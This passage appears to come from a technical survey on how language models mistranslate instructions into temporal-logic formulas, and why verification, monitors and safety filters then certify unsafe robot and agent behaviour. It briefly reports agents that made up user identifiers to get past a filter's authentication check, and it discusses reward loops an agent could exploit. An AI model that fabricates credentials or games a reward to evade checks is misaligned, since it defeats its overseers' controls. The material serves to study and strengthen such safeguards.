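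Zuzuárregui and Carpin also collected about 50 missions from farm workers and managers and tested four that suited the robot, all in simulation. One farmer asked for 300 feet of long bean, although his field measures only about 285 by 275 feet. The model had these dimensions. Zuzuárregui and Carpin point out that the robot could not plant a row that long in either direction without leaving the field, which could be dangerous. Yet their results list what appears to be the same mission as successful in all five attempts, and their definition of success includes satisfying the user's intent.

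In this case, the plan probably followed the farmer's words too literally. He had only estimated his field's length and would presumably have rejected a plan that took the robot past the edge. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that the system should also verify constraints that apply to every mission. "Stay inside the field" is an "always" requirement, though a co-safe formula can impose it until the mission ends.

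The planner succeeded in 63 of 70 attempts, five on each of 14 missions. Six of the seven failures came from two missions with implicit wording, such as "low" in place of a number. A failure may mean that the translators and the arbiter never agreed, so the robot did not move, or that they agreed on a mission the user did not want. Zuzuárregui and Carpin's counts do not distinguish these outcomes, so the new planner's rate of silent errors is unknown.

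### Errors in the description of the actions

If a language model also writes the description of the actions, the plan can be wrong even when the goal is right. Huang and Zhang (2024), in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, had models write both the PDDL domain and problem files for standard planning puzzles. They checked each plan against the correct domain, which the models had not seen.

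On 100 block-stacking problems, a planner found plans from 64 of GPT-4o's formal descriptions, and 60 of the plans were correct. The planner could not distinguish the other four, about 6% of the plans found, from the correct ones. When GPT-4o wrote the plans directly, only 33 of 100 were correct, so writing a formal description helped considerably. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, the gap between plans found and correct plans was often much larger.

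The 6% is far below the 74% of solvable files that were wrong in Planetarium, partly because the two benchmarks count different things. Planetarium compares the files, whereas Huang and Zhang check only whether the plan works, and a faulty file can still produce a working plan. Their descriptions of these 100 problems were also unusually easy to translate because they are almost word-for-word renderings of the PDDL. Performance fell with more natural descriptions, because people leave out facts that seem obvious, such as that the top block of a stack has nothing on it, and the models often failed to fill them in.

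Only some of the errors stop the planner from finding a plan. GPT-4o sometimes left out the rule that lifting a block uncovers the one beneath it. The planner then treats the lower block as permanently covered, so it finds no plan for any task that requires moving that block. A common error among the open models was to swap the two blocks in the conditions for stacking. To put block A on block B, the arm must be holding A, and B must have nothing on it. With the blocks swapped, the planner has the arm pick up B and then "stack" A, which the arm is not holding. The planner still reports success, and the mistake shows only when someone tries to carry out the plan.

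Xu and colleagues found similar omissions in TESS, where GPT-4.1 writes short Python functions that describe each action. The functions were mostly accurate but missed some restrictions, such as that a robot with both hands full cannot operate anything else and that nobody can open a dishwasher while it is running. When the goals were already correct, correcting the functions raised the success rate from 82.0% to 92.5%. In this system, errors about the actions therefore caused about five times as many failures as errors about the goal.

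Errors in the action descriptions are often easier to notice than a wrong goal, because some step of the plan fails when the robot attempts it. TESS doesn't use such failures to detect errors, but a robot could. Some errors in the action descriptions, however, don't cause any step to fail. Suppose the office robot's domain file omits that entering the short corridor puts the robot on wet floor. The correct constraint, (always (not (on-wet-floor))), then holds in every state the planner predicts, and the robot walks through the puddle without any action failing.

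### Corrections to generated reward machines

In reinforcement learning, ARM-FM provides a record of errors that people corrected in machine-written specifications. Creus Castanyer and colleagues list seven environments or groups of environments and report whether a person had to change the reward machine for each. In four of the seven, nobody did, and these include a Minecraft-like world in which the agent has to gather wood, stone and iron before it can mine a diamond. The other three needed these corrections:

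| Environment | Fault in the generated machine | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| UnlockPickup, a grid world with a locked door | No transition for an agent that drops the key | A transition that records the lost progress |
| KeyCorridor, a grid world with a hidden key | Rewards too rare for learning | Intermediate rewards, for example for entering a new room |
| Meta-World, a simulated robot arm | Reward values that favoured grasping an object and leaving it there | New reward values for the same events |

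The missing transition in UnlockPickup is the case closest to a mistranslation. Without that transition, the machine still records that the agent has the key after the agent has dropped it, so the agent receives an instruction for the next stage that it cannot carry out.

The machine gives the agent a reward of 0.1 for picking up the key. If dropping the key only returned the machine to its earlier state, the agent could collect this reward repeatedly by dropping the key and picking it up. The corrected machine therefore also deducts 0.1 for losing the key, so the loop's total reward is zero. Creus Castanyer and colleagues prove that if no loop in the machine has a positive total reward and the final reward is larger than anything the agent can collect without finishing, the best policy for the machine's reward is also best for the original task.

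KeyCorridor's machine may have described the task correctly, since the only complaint was that it gave too few rewards to learn from. Meta-World is the only case where the table describes what the agent did. The arm grasped the object without moving it to the target, which made the problem apparent. The person who corrected the machine judged its events appropriate and changed only the reward values.

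All of these agents also had a second source of reward, which a user's robot might not have. ARM-FM adds the machine's reward to the environment's reward, which the benchmark designers wrote by hand, for completing the task. The agent therefore still receives a correct signal when the machine is faulty, and the researchers can measure success at the real task. If the user's sentence were the only statement of the task, the agent would have only the machine's reward, and a high score would not show whether the machine was right.

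One could use this set-up to test silent errors directly by training one agent on the faulty UnlockPickup machine and another on the corrected version. Neither agent would receive the environment's reward during training, and it would be used only to score the results. Creus Castanyer and colleagues' table of corrections does not give success rates for the uncorrected machines.

They also had open models of various sizes write reward machines for 1,000 tasks in another grid world, XLand-MiniGrid, and nobody corrected the machines. Another language model, Qwen3-30B, judged whether the machines were correct and rated those from larger models more highly. But a judge can misread a task in the same way as the model that wrote the machine. The multi-task training runs used no more than ten of the tasks, so most of the machines have no trained agent whose behaviour could confirm or contradict the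 judge.

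## What a proof of a mistranslated formula guarantees

Zuzuárregui and Carpin's farm robot starts only after a model checker has shown that every run of its mission satisfies a formula. A farmer who hears this will probably conclude that the robot is going to do what it was told. That conclusion depends on an argument with two premises:

1. Every run of the system satisfies the formula.
2. Every run that satisfies the formula is one the user would accept.
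3. Therefore, every run of the system is one the user would accept.

The argument is valid, but verification establishes only its first premise. The second premise is the containment condition from the section on optimizers, which holds when the formula is too strong and fails when it is too weak. A verifier cannot test this condition because, like an optimizer, it is not given the instruction. False assurance is being confident in the conclusion after checking only the first premise.

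In formal methods, "correct" means that code conforms to its specification, according to Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025). This use of the word makes the gap easy to overlook. The newsletter gives the example of a function called *inc* that should add 1 to a number but subtracts 1. If the specification requires only that the function turn an integer into an integer, the function is provably correct.

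### A correct verdict on the wet route

Suppose the translator has produced F lab ∧ F ¬wet, and the office robot's policy takes the short route. Nothing in that building is random, so the policy has a single run:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | – | – | – | wet | – | – | lab |

A model checker searches for a counterexample, which is a run of the system that satisfies the formula's negation. Here the negation is G ¬lab ∨ G wet, "the robot never reaches the lab, or it is on wet floor at every step". The run reaches the lab at step 6 and is dry at step 0, so it satisfies neither half. The model checker therefore finds no counterexample and correctly reports that the policy satisfies the formula.

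The negation of the correct formula is G ¬lab ∨ F wet. The same run satisfies F wet because wet holds at step 3, so the model checker would print the run as a counterexample. The model checker can therefore find the puddle only when the formula forbids it.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) make this argument in general form in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies. They warn that a model checker given the wrong formula can pass an unsafe plan, and conclude that the specification, rather than the verification algorithm, limits what the whole process can guarantee. This logic holds whatever the error rates are, but it is less clear how often it matters in practice. Their main figure, Planetarium's 24.8%, is the share of files that were correct, not the share of verdicts that were misleading. They also give seven of their nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty of evidence.

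### When every check uses the same formula

In the example, the planner derived the policy from the formula, so checking the policy against that formula was bound to succeed unless the planner had a bug. The same problem affects a team that uses one formula for the training objective, the run-time monitor (a program that raises an alarm if the agent's actual trace violates the formula) and the measure of success.

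Training with F lab ∧ F ¬wet ends with a satisfaction rate of 100%. The monitor marks F ¬wet as fulfilled at step 0 and F lab at step 6, and it raises no alarm. In a final test of 100 trips, the team counts every trip as a success, although the robot walked through the puddle each time.

These checks are still worth having. The success rate can show that the agent has not learned the task, and the monitor can show that the real building differs from the simulated one. But each check compares behaviour with the formula, so their agreement is no evidence that the formula matches the sentence. Suppose the team believes that each check misses one serious fault in ten. If the checks failed independently, only one fault in 1,000 would escape all three. But a fault in the formula escapes all three every time, so the chance of one getting through is the chance that the translator makes a harmful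 mistake.

A measure of success that doesn't come from the formula can reveal a mistranslation. Examples are the hand-written rewards in ARM-FM's benchmarks and the reference goals of Xu and colleagues. A second translation of the same sentence is only partly independent of the first, since different models can get the same sentence wrong, as most did with Newcomb and Ochoa's manual-override requirement.

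### Filters that enforce a mistranslated rule

Many systems add a filter that checks each action before the agent carries it out. In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez built one, which they call a shield, for a simulated four-legged robot. A language model turns a spoken-style command into a proposed action, such as a gait and a speed. The shield checks the proposal against the current sensor readings and substitutes a safe action if the proposal is unsafe. An algorithm builds the shield from temporal-logic rules before the robot moves, so the robot's behaviour is "correct-by-construction with respect to the specification", whatever the language model proposes.

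One of their rules limits the robot to speed level 3, on a scale from 0 to 15, whenever the ground is slippery. In shorthand it is G (slippery → slow). A misunderstood command cannot make the robot run on ice, because the shield would replace the action. But SafeTap's language model translates only the commands. If a model also translated the rules, the shield would enforce its mistakes just as reliably:

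| Rule enforced | What the shield does |
|---|---|
| F (slippery → slow) | On dry ground the rule is fulfilled at step 0, and the shield then allows any speed on ice |
| G slow | Keeps the robot slow everywhere |
| G (slippery → ¬slow) | On ice, replaces a slow action with a fast one |

The too-strong rule, G slow, is a nuisance that the user will notice. The too-weak rule, F (slippery → slow), is trivially satisfied because the ground was not slippery at the start. It leaves the robot about as safe as it would be without a shield, but the owner believes the robot is shielded. The rule with the misplaced negation is worse than no shield because it overrides an agent that was behaving well. A filter that banned the rug instead of the wet floor would likewise turn a well-behaved office robot away from the dry route and into the puddle.

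*MENTOR* (2026) applies the idea to software agents that act by calling tools. It formalizes the agent's manual as an LTL template and a set of solver constraints, then checks every tool call against both. If the template omits a clause of the manual, calls that break that clause will pass, and the records will contain only approved calls. Reported compliance rates need the same caution. Dantas and colleagues cite a filter called Agent-C that raised GPT-5's conformance from 83.7% to 100%, but these figures measure conformance only to the formal rules.

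In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2024), Yang, Raman and colleagues report an experiment with real translation errors. They gave a GPT-4 agent 20 household tasks in VirtualHome, with up to five rules for each, such as "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it". GPT-4 also translated the rules into LTL. A filter blocked any action that would violate a formula and explained the violation, so that the agent could choose another. One set of rules concerned only the order of visiting rooms, and the other also involved objects.

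| Agent | Room rules: safe | Room rules: task done | Object rules: safe | Object rules: task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
| Rules in English in the prompt | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Filter with unchecked translations | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Filter with expert-checked formulas | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

Even the unchecked filter made the agent much safer than English rules in the prompt did. Still, the agent broke a rule in 16% of the runs with room rules and 6% of those with object rules, presumably without the filter flagging it. It also completed fewer tasks, which Yang, Raman and colleagues attribute to mistranslated constraints. So some formulas seem to have allowed too much, while others seem to have forbidden something the task required.

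The 84% is informative only because the score did not come from the filter's own formulas, by which the agent would presumably have scored 100%. The 100% in the last row appears to be such a score, with the experts' formulas used for both filtering and scoring. It shows that the filter enforces the formulas it is given, but not whether the experts overlooked anything, as Greenman and colleagues' survey showed experts do. For a later trial on a physical robot, the researchers state that they assume the checked formulas contain no mistranslation.

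Agents may also work around a filter. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which filters stopped up to 94% of an agent's unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. Some blocked agents made up user identifiers to get past an authentication check. A gap in a rule would give such an agent an easier way past the filter.

### Faulty programs that pass verification

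The closest measurements of how often a successful proof misleads come from software. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 1,403 human-written C programs from programming contests, 500 correct and 903 faulty. They gave a language model the contest's problem statement and one program, without revealing whether the program was correct. The model wrote a specification in ACSL, a language for stating what a C function requires and guarantees. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

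A proof that a faulty program meets a faithful specification should fail, but some proofs for faulty programs succeeded. Wang and colleagues ran test cases to sort the specifications used in those proofs into those that had followed the faulty code and those that were too weak to expose the fault.

| Model | Valid specifications for faulty programs | Proof succeeded | Followed the code | Too weak | Correct programs proved |
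|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 33 | 27 | 6 | 126 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 83 | 48 | 35 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 69 | 36 | 33 | 78 |

Someone who has just seen a proof succeed needs to know what share of proved programs are faulty. For GPT-5.5 it is 21% (33 of 159), even though only 4.5% of its valid specifications let a faulty program through. It is 47% for DeepSeek-v4-pro and 53% for GPT-5.4-mini. These shares are high partly because the benchmark contains more faulty programs than correct ones. With equal numbers of each, they would be about 13%, 33% and 39%.

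In 27 of GPT-5.5's 33 cases (81.82%), the specification had followed the faulty code. This is the common-source problem again, because the program being tested was also a source for the test. Copying an expression from the code also makes the proof easier, whether or not the expression is correct. One contest problem defines a growing diamond of cells step by step, and a correct program computes their number as 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it specified that the result must equal 2n(n − 1) + 1, and the verifier proved this immediately. When it also saw the problem statement, it specified the step-by-step definition, which was arguably more faithful, but the verifier could not carry out the necessary induction.

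Across the three models, the verifier proved 22.7% of the correct programs when the model wrote the specification from the code alone, 18.5% when it used the code and the problem statement, and 9.3% when it used the problem statement and only the function's signature. A team that chose among these methods by the rate of successful proofs would therefore choose the one that leaves out the problem statement.

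Wang and colleagues also tried HoarePrompt, in which a model reasons through the program in plain language and then judges whether it meets the requirement. With GPT-5.5, on 557 of the programs, it accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the faulty ones. With equal numbers of each, about 7% of the accepted programs would be faulty, compared with 13% for the formal proofs. An informal judgement was therefore somewhat more reliable here than a proof of a model-written specification. (The study's own comparison is harsher on the proofs, but it counts a faulty program as accepted unless its specification was classed as correct, even if the proof failed.)

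All three models ran without their thinking mode, which may have lowered their scores. The automatic sorting agreed only moderately with human judgement, so the split between copied and weak specifications is approximate. The number of successful proofs does not depend on this sorting.

Copying is less of a risk for agents, because a translator of instructions usually has no policy in front of it whose faults it could copy. Without the copied specifications, only six of GPT-5.5's 727 would remain. But gaps in a formula are a greater risk for agents. The contest programs' faults didn't come from the specifications, so a weak specification let a faulty program through only if it happened to miss that program's fault. A planner builds its behaviour from the formula, so whatever it builds will pass, and the behaviour can go wrong wherever the formula has a gap. Copying could also return in systems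 that revise a formula after watching the agent, as AutoSpec does when it takes waypoints from successful trips.

### Theorem statements that say something else

A second comparison comes from Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if it establishes the formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that the kernel cannot check whether that statement means the same thing as the one in the textbook.

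*Ground False* (An and colleagues, 2026) audited 367 formal statements from ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, and found 204 (56%) unfaithful to their source. Of these, 104 are false, so attempts to prove them should fail. The other 100 are not false, so a prover could validly prove something other than the textbook exercise. Some of them may claim more than the exercise does, in which case a proof would also establish the exercise.

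*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) gives the example of a corrected item whose exercise concerns vector spaces over the real or complex numbers. The released statement covered only complex vector spaces, so the kernel would accept a proof that left the real case unproved.

Such errors accumulate when one system both translates and proves. For miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, earlier work reported 97% accuracy in translation and 69% in proving. If the two success rates were independent, a combined system should solve about 67% of the problems. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* reports that the best combined system solves about 36% when the proof has to match the original problem. It attributes much of the loss to mismatches between the formal and informal statements, which affect more than half of the benchmark.

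Newer models may formalize problems more accurately. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a test for problems with a single answer. If a prover can prove two different answers from the same formal statement, the statement must be wrong. The test flagged 1.8% of the competition problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had formalized. This is a lower bound on the error rate, because the test catches only statements loose enough to allow two answers, and only when the prover finds both proofs.

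ProofNet's 56% should not be read as an error rate for robot instructions. ProofNet released its statements as reference answers, and the auditors' method gave rates from 4.8% to 60.0% on six other benchmarks, a range they attribute mostly to how carefully each set was curated. Mathematical statements also draw on large libraries of definitions, whereas F lab ∧ G ¬wet has two propositions and four operators. Proofs have the same limit in both settings, however. Specialists published ProofNet's statements in 2023 and others ran provers on them, but successful proofs could not reveal which of the true statements were unfaithful.

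### What a proof still contributes

A proof still rules out a large class of errors, including the badly designed rewards, described in the section on optimizers, that made agents fail a correct formula. A proof of a too-strong formula guarantees everything intended, and even a proof of a too-weak one guarantees part of it. For example, a robot that satisfies F lab ∧ F ¬wet will at least reach the lab. According to Computer Things, a bug in the proof checker is far less likely than any other cause of failure in verified code. Optimizers can find such bugs, though. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug in older versions of Lean.

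Defenders of formal specifications also argue that they reduce what a person has to review. *Djinnlang* (2026) presents a programming language in which people write only the specification and a language model writes the code and the proof. To specify sorting, the programmer states that the output is a rearrangement of the input and that it is in order. This is shorter than a sorting algorithm and closer to what the programmer means. A reviewer can see an unwanted condition on the page, such as a requirement that each number be strictly larger than the one before. But if the programmer forgets the rearrangement condition, the reviewer has to notice that it is missing, and a program that always returns an empty list can be proved correct.

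Reviewers miss errors in short statements too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people formalized and reviewed 50 theorems from a leading journal, and later audits by language models found mistakes in 11 of the formalizations. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, has had 511 corrections of this kind. Auditors can also make mistakes. One statement that Ammanamanchi and colleagues list as defective omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which they call essential. But the statement is true without that condition, given the axiom of choice, which Lean's mathematical library uses. A robot's formula should be much easier to review than any of these statements, but the reviewer may also be much less expert.

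The remaining defence is that a failed proof exposes a bad specification. This works for many specifications that are too strong. The version of sorting that requires strictly increasing output fails when an input contains the same number twice. In tests of model-written specifications reported in *Specula* (2026), one agent assumed that a security protocol verifies a certificate at a point where the protocol does not guarantee this. The model checker reported a violation that turned out not to be a bug in the code.

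Somebody has to work that out, however, because a failed proof doesn't show whether the program or the specification is at fault, and an automatic repair loop may fix the wrong one. With GPT-5.5, Wang and colleagues obtained 384 valid specifications for correct programs, but proofs failed for 258 of them. When they let the models revise specifications after failed proofs, GPT-5.5's results on correct programs improved. On faulty programs, its share of faithful specifications peaked after one revision and then declined. They suspect that further revisions can make a specification fit the faulty code more closely.

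A too-weak specification doesn't make a proof fail, so the defence does not apply to it. Verification concentrates such errors among the results that pass. In a simplified example, half of 100 programs are faulty. Of their specifications, 88 are correct, six are too weak and accept every program, and six are too strong and reject every program, with each kind split evenly between correct and faulty programs. Fifty programs pass: 44 correct programs with correct specifications, and six programs with too-weak specifications, three of which are faulty programs. Too-weak specifications therefore rise from 6% before verification to 12% among the programs that passed, while no too-strong ones remain.

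Occasionally people notice that a specification is too weak because the proof comes too easily. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that the formal version of Erdős Problem 124, an open question in number theory, was weaker than intended, and that nobody noticed until a proof of that version appeared. People presumably looked at the proof closely because a solution to an Erdős problem is news, but a robot's successful trip to the lab would not get the same scrutiny.

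## Errors that can be found without knowing what the user meant

Software can check for some signs of a bad formula, including a suspiciously easy proof. These checks use only the formula and, in some cases, a model of the environment. Since they need neither the user's sentence nor a reference formula, a system can run them on every translation.

Parsing takes the least work of these checks, but of the robot's wrong formulas, it catches only broken ones such as "F lab ∧ G". When a system forces its translator to follow the grammar, most of the parser errors that would have warned of a bad translation disappear. *LTLGuard* does this for small models by blocking any output that the grammar does not allow and adding similar solved examples to the prompt. On 70 requirements, this raised the share of valid formulas from Mistral 7B from 10.0% to 92.8%, and the share of correct ones from 7.1% to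 38.5%. The share of outputs that parse but are wrong also rose, from about 3% to about 54%.

### Contradictions and tautologies

A satisfiability check determines whether at least one trace satisfies the formula. *LTL satisfiability checking* (Rozier and Vardi, 2007) shows that any model checker can do this. The engineer builds a "universal" model, which can produce every possible trace, and uses the model checker to test whether all its traces satisfy the formula's negation. If the formula is satisfiable, the model checker returns a counterexample, which is a trace that satisfies the formula. For F lab ∧ G ¬lab, the model checker finds no counterexample, so the formula is a contradiction.

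Running the same test on the formula's negation shows whether the formula is valid, meaning true on every trace. This catches F lab ∨ G ¬lab. Rozier and Vardi recommend always running both tests, because every system passes verification against a valid formula and fails against a contradiction.

A tautology can look like a reasonable specification. In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues describe a beginner who wants to say that an error signal, once on, stays on forever, and writes G (error → (error U error)). An "until" is fulfilled immediately if its second part already holds, so the formula requires only that the signal be on whenever it is on. A grounding mistake can also produce a tautology. If a translator links both "request" and "grant" to the same signal, "every request is eventually granted" becomes G (request → F request), which is always true because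 "eventually" includes now.

The satisfiability check has to use the same kind of trace as the agent. Reinforcement learners often train in episodes of fixed length, so *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) uses LTL on finite traces, where X φ is false at the last step because there is no next step. Suppose the user wants the robot to go to the lab and stay there, and the translator writes F lab ∧ G (lab → X lab). This formula is satisfiable on infinite traces. On a finite trace, a robot that reaches the lab must stay there through the last step, where the formula still requires X lab, which is false. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable on finite traces, but a checker built for infinite traces will not report this.

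Checkers also have bugs. Rozier and Vardi tested the programs publicly available in 2006 for converting LTL into automata and found that many gave wrong results on large formulas without warning. Spot was the only one they considered to be of industrial quality. Quansah and Bonnah use Spot for their equivalence tests, as do several other recent studies.

### Requirements that conflict

Each requirement in a set can be satisfiable while the set as a whole is not, so the check should also cover the conjunction of all requirements. *LTLGuard* does this and reports an unsatisfiable core, a small subset of the requirements that already conflict. Its test set had three sentences: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The correct translation is

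G (request → F granted) ∧ G ¬granted ∧ F request

No trace satisfies all three parts, although any two are compatible. When the second sentence was "no request shall be granted", the translator wrote G ¬request instead of G ¬granted. This formula directly contradicts F request, and *LTLGuard* counts it as a translation error that the check detected.

However, the check returns "unsatisfiable" for both translations. The results differ only in the core, which contains all three requirements in the correct version and two in the wrong one, so somebody has to read the core. Without the third sentence, a system that never receives a request would satisfy both translations.

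Given another wording, "requests are never granted", one version of *LTLGuard* translated each sentence correctly but joined the formulas with "or". A disjunction is satisfiable if any one of its parts is, so this error hid a real conflict.

For the office robot, a conflict check is most useful when the building already has rules written as formulas. If one of them is G ¬wet and the translator drops a negation, producing F lab ∧ F wet, the two formulas conflict and the check reveals the error.

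### Demands that the robot cannot meet

A planner with a model of the environment can also test whether a satisfiable formula can be achieved in that environment. In the two-route building, the planner rejects F lab ∧ G ¬wet ∧ G ¬rug because the short route crosses the puddle and the long one crosses the rug.

The test is more demanding when the system doesn't control everything that happens. Fisman and colleagues divide the propositions into inputs, which the environment sets, and outputs, which the system sets. A formula is realizable if some system satisfies it whatever the inputs are. A formula that restricts the inputs can therefore be satisfiable but not realizable. For example, G (busy → F (grant ∧ ¬busy)) requires *busy* to eventually become false whenever it is true. If *busy* is an input, no system can guarantee that.

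Suppose a cleaner in the robot's building may mop any part of the corridor at any time, even under the robot. No controller can guarantee G ¬wet, so the realizability check rejects the correct formula. The check accepts the mistranslation, F lab ∧ F ¬wet, if the robot starts on dry floor and can always get to the lab. A system that kept revising the translation until it was realizable could replace the correct formula with the mistranslation.

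Any behaviour that satisfies a formula also satisfies every weaker one, so if the correct formula is satisfiable, achievable and realizable, every weaker version is too. These three checks can therefore find errors that add or change requirements, but not errors that only drop part of the request. This fits the Planetarium result that 74% of GPT-4o's solvable problem files were wrong.

Even a formula that is too strong, such as F G lab ∧ G ¬wet, passes if the robot can meet the extra demand.

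### Conditions that never arise

The standard example of a requirement that holds for the wrong reason is G (request → F grant), which means "every request is eventually followed by a grant". In a system that never issues a request, the formula is true at every step, even if the part that issues grants is broken. Engineers call this vacuous satisfaction. *TLA+-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for translating English into the specification language TLA+, treats it separately from its eight categories of reported failure and raises the question of how many specifications pass the checker but verify nothing.

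The usual test for vacuity replaces part of the formula with something harder to satisfy and verifies the system again. If the harder formula also holds, the replaced part played no role. Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, explain how to choose the replacement. A part under an even number of negations becomes "false", and a part under an odd number becomes "true". The arrow hides a negation, since request → F grant means ¬request ∨ F grant, so *request* counts as negated. This gives two harder formulas:

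| Part replaced | Replacement | Harder formula | If it holds in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| grant | false | G ¬request | No request ever occurs |
| request | true | G F grant | Grants keep coming whether or not anyone asks |

*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) quotes the observation that made vacuity a research topic. In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa wrote that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The 20% figure comes from one group's experience with chip designs, so it is weak evidence of how often language models' translations are vacuous. It does show that a successful first proof often established little, even when specialists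 had set it up.

Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) note in *Vacuity in practice* that in several later studies, engineers did not consider every vacuity a problem. This may be partly because the definitions of vacuity had broadened since 1997. Ben-David and colleagues propose checking for a narrower kind, in which a triggering condition never occurs, and extend this idea to conditions that involve time. In their experience this kind always indicates a problem, and the check adds almost nothing to the running time.

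Ben-David and Kupferman (2013), in *A framework for ranking vacuity results*, rank the results instead. They calculate how likely the harder formula is to hold on a random trace. A random trace almost surely contains a request, so G ¬request has probability 0, and a system that satisfies it is suspicious. G F grant has probability 1, so satisfying it is unremarkable. An office robot that visits the lab every hour regardless of calls satisfies "whenever someone calls, go to the lab" in this second, harmless way.

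A vacuous result is a bigger concern when an optimizer builds the behaviour, because the optimizer may be able to prevent the formula's condition from arising. Suppose a user tells a robot to deliver every parcel it picks up, and the translator writes G (parcel → F delivered). The easiest way to satisfy this is never to pick up a parcel. *Synthesizing Non Vacuous Systems* addresses this by requiring the generated system to have at least one "interesting witness" for each stricter version of the formula, meaning a run that satisfies the original formula but not the stricter one. Here the stricter version is G ¬parcel, so the system must have a run in which the robot picks up a parcel and delivers it.

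*LASA* (2025), which has language models write security properties for chips, also discusses vacuity checking and interesting witnesses. An engineer can look at a witness, which is a run that satisfies the property, and judge whether it is the kind of success they had in mind.

Tests of a trained agent can also pass vacuously. If a team runs 100 trials of "whenever someone calls, go to the lab" and nobody calls, all 100 pass. Ball and Kupferman call this weak vacuity, meaning that part of the specification makes no difference in the tests. If it makes no difference in any run of the system, they call it strong vacuity. In this example, either the team needs more tests or calls cannot occur in its system. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* proposes a measure of vacuity for policies learned from temporal-logic rewards, where a high satisfaction rate could otherwise hide the problem.

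A condition that is too narrow but sometimes holds is not vacuous. For example, the condition in GPT 5-mini's manual-override formula holds in normal operation.

### A requirement that the robot has already met

The replacement test finds no vacuity in F lab ∧ F ¬wet, although the formula seems like an obvious case, since the robot starts on dry floor and F ¬wet is true before it moves. The test replaces *lab*, which is under no negation, with "false", and F false can never hold. It replaces *wet*, which is under one negation, with "true", and F ¬true can never hold either. Replacing the whole of F ¬wet with "false" also produces a contradiction. No system satisfies a contradiction, so by this test every part of the formula matters.

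The replacement test checks whether the system would satisfy a harder requirement, but the useful question here is whether F ¬wet excludes anything the robot could do. The checker therefore tests whether every path the environment allows satisfies F ¬wet. It must use the model of the building rather than the finished policy, because a policy that satisfies the whole formula satisfies each of its conjuncts.

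Suppose the robot in the two-route building can also wait at the start forever. The table shows which paths satisfy each part of each formula.

| Part of a formula | Waits forever | Short route | Long route | Excludes a path? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F lab | no | yes | yes | yes |
| G ¬wet | yes | no | yes | yes |
| F ¬wet | yes | yes | yes | **no** |
| ¬wet U lab | no | no | yes | yes |
| F wet | no | yes | no | yes |
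| G ¬rug | yes | yes | no | yes |

Only F ¬wet rules out no plans. A planner could report that this part of the formula makes no difference, and a user who had just asked the robot to keep off the wet floor would know something was wrong.

The same idea applies to parts of a formula. In F (lab ∧ G ¬wet), which starts the ban only on arrival, the checker can replace G ¬wet with "true" and get F lab. In this building, where the robot stays in the lab once it gets there, both formulas accept the same two routes, so the checker reports that the ban has no effect. If the robot had to return and could choose a wet or a dry way back, the ban would exclude some paths and the formula would pass the check, although it would still let the robot take a wet route to the lab.

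This check can also reveal a grounding error. If the translator ties *wet* to a corridor that the robot can't enter, G ¬wet holds on every path in the model, and the checker reports that the ban has no effect. It gives the same report for a correct formula in a building where all the floors are dry, but this false alarm is fairly harmless because the user can confirm the request. The check misses the error if the robot can enter the wrong corridor, because the ban then excludes some paths.

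A reinforcement learner usually has no model of its building before training, but showing that F ¬wet is redundant requires only the fact that the robot starts on dry floor. If the system adds this fact to the formula, giving ¬wet ∧ F lab ∧ F ¬wet, then F ¬wet follows from ¬wet on every trace. A check that uses only the formula can then find the redundancy.

### Inherent vacuity

Fisman and colleagues developed such checks for cases where no system exists yet. They call a formula inherently vacuous if one can replace part of it, in a way that would normally make it harder to satisfy, and get an equivalent formula. Their example is

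G (busy → F grant) ∧ G (¬busy → F grant)

At every step the system is either busy or not, so the formula is equivalent to G F grant and *busy* plays no role. They prove that a formula is inherently vacuous in this sense exactly when every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. For ordinary (closed) systems, the test, like satisfiability checking, needs memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula.

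The check finds some errors that satisfiability and validity checks miss. Suppose an engineer wants to say that if no grant comes one step after a request, none may come two steps after it. A wrong attempt that Fisman and colleagues discuss is

G ¬(req → X (¬grant → X grant))

A negated implication is true only when its first part is true and its second part is false. This formula therefore requires a request at every step, with no grant at either of the next two steps, so nothing is granted after step 0. The formula is neither a contradiction nor a tautology, but it is inherently vacuous because replacing the second *grant* with "false" does not change its meaning.

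Another variant finds redundant conjuncts by testing replacements that make the formula easier to satisfy. It would flag F lab ∧ (¬wet U lab), because "until" already requires the robot to reach the lab. The extra F lab is harmless, but people may add it when they misread "until", so it is a reason to check the "until" again. The reader might then notice that the "until" does not cover the way home. If the translator writes only ¬wet U lab, the check reports nothing, because nothing is redundant.

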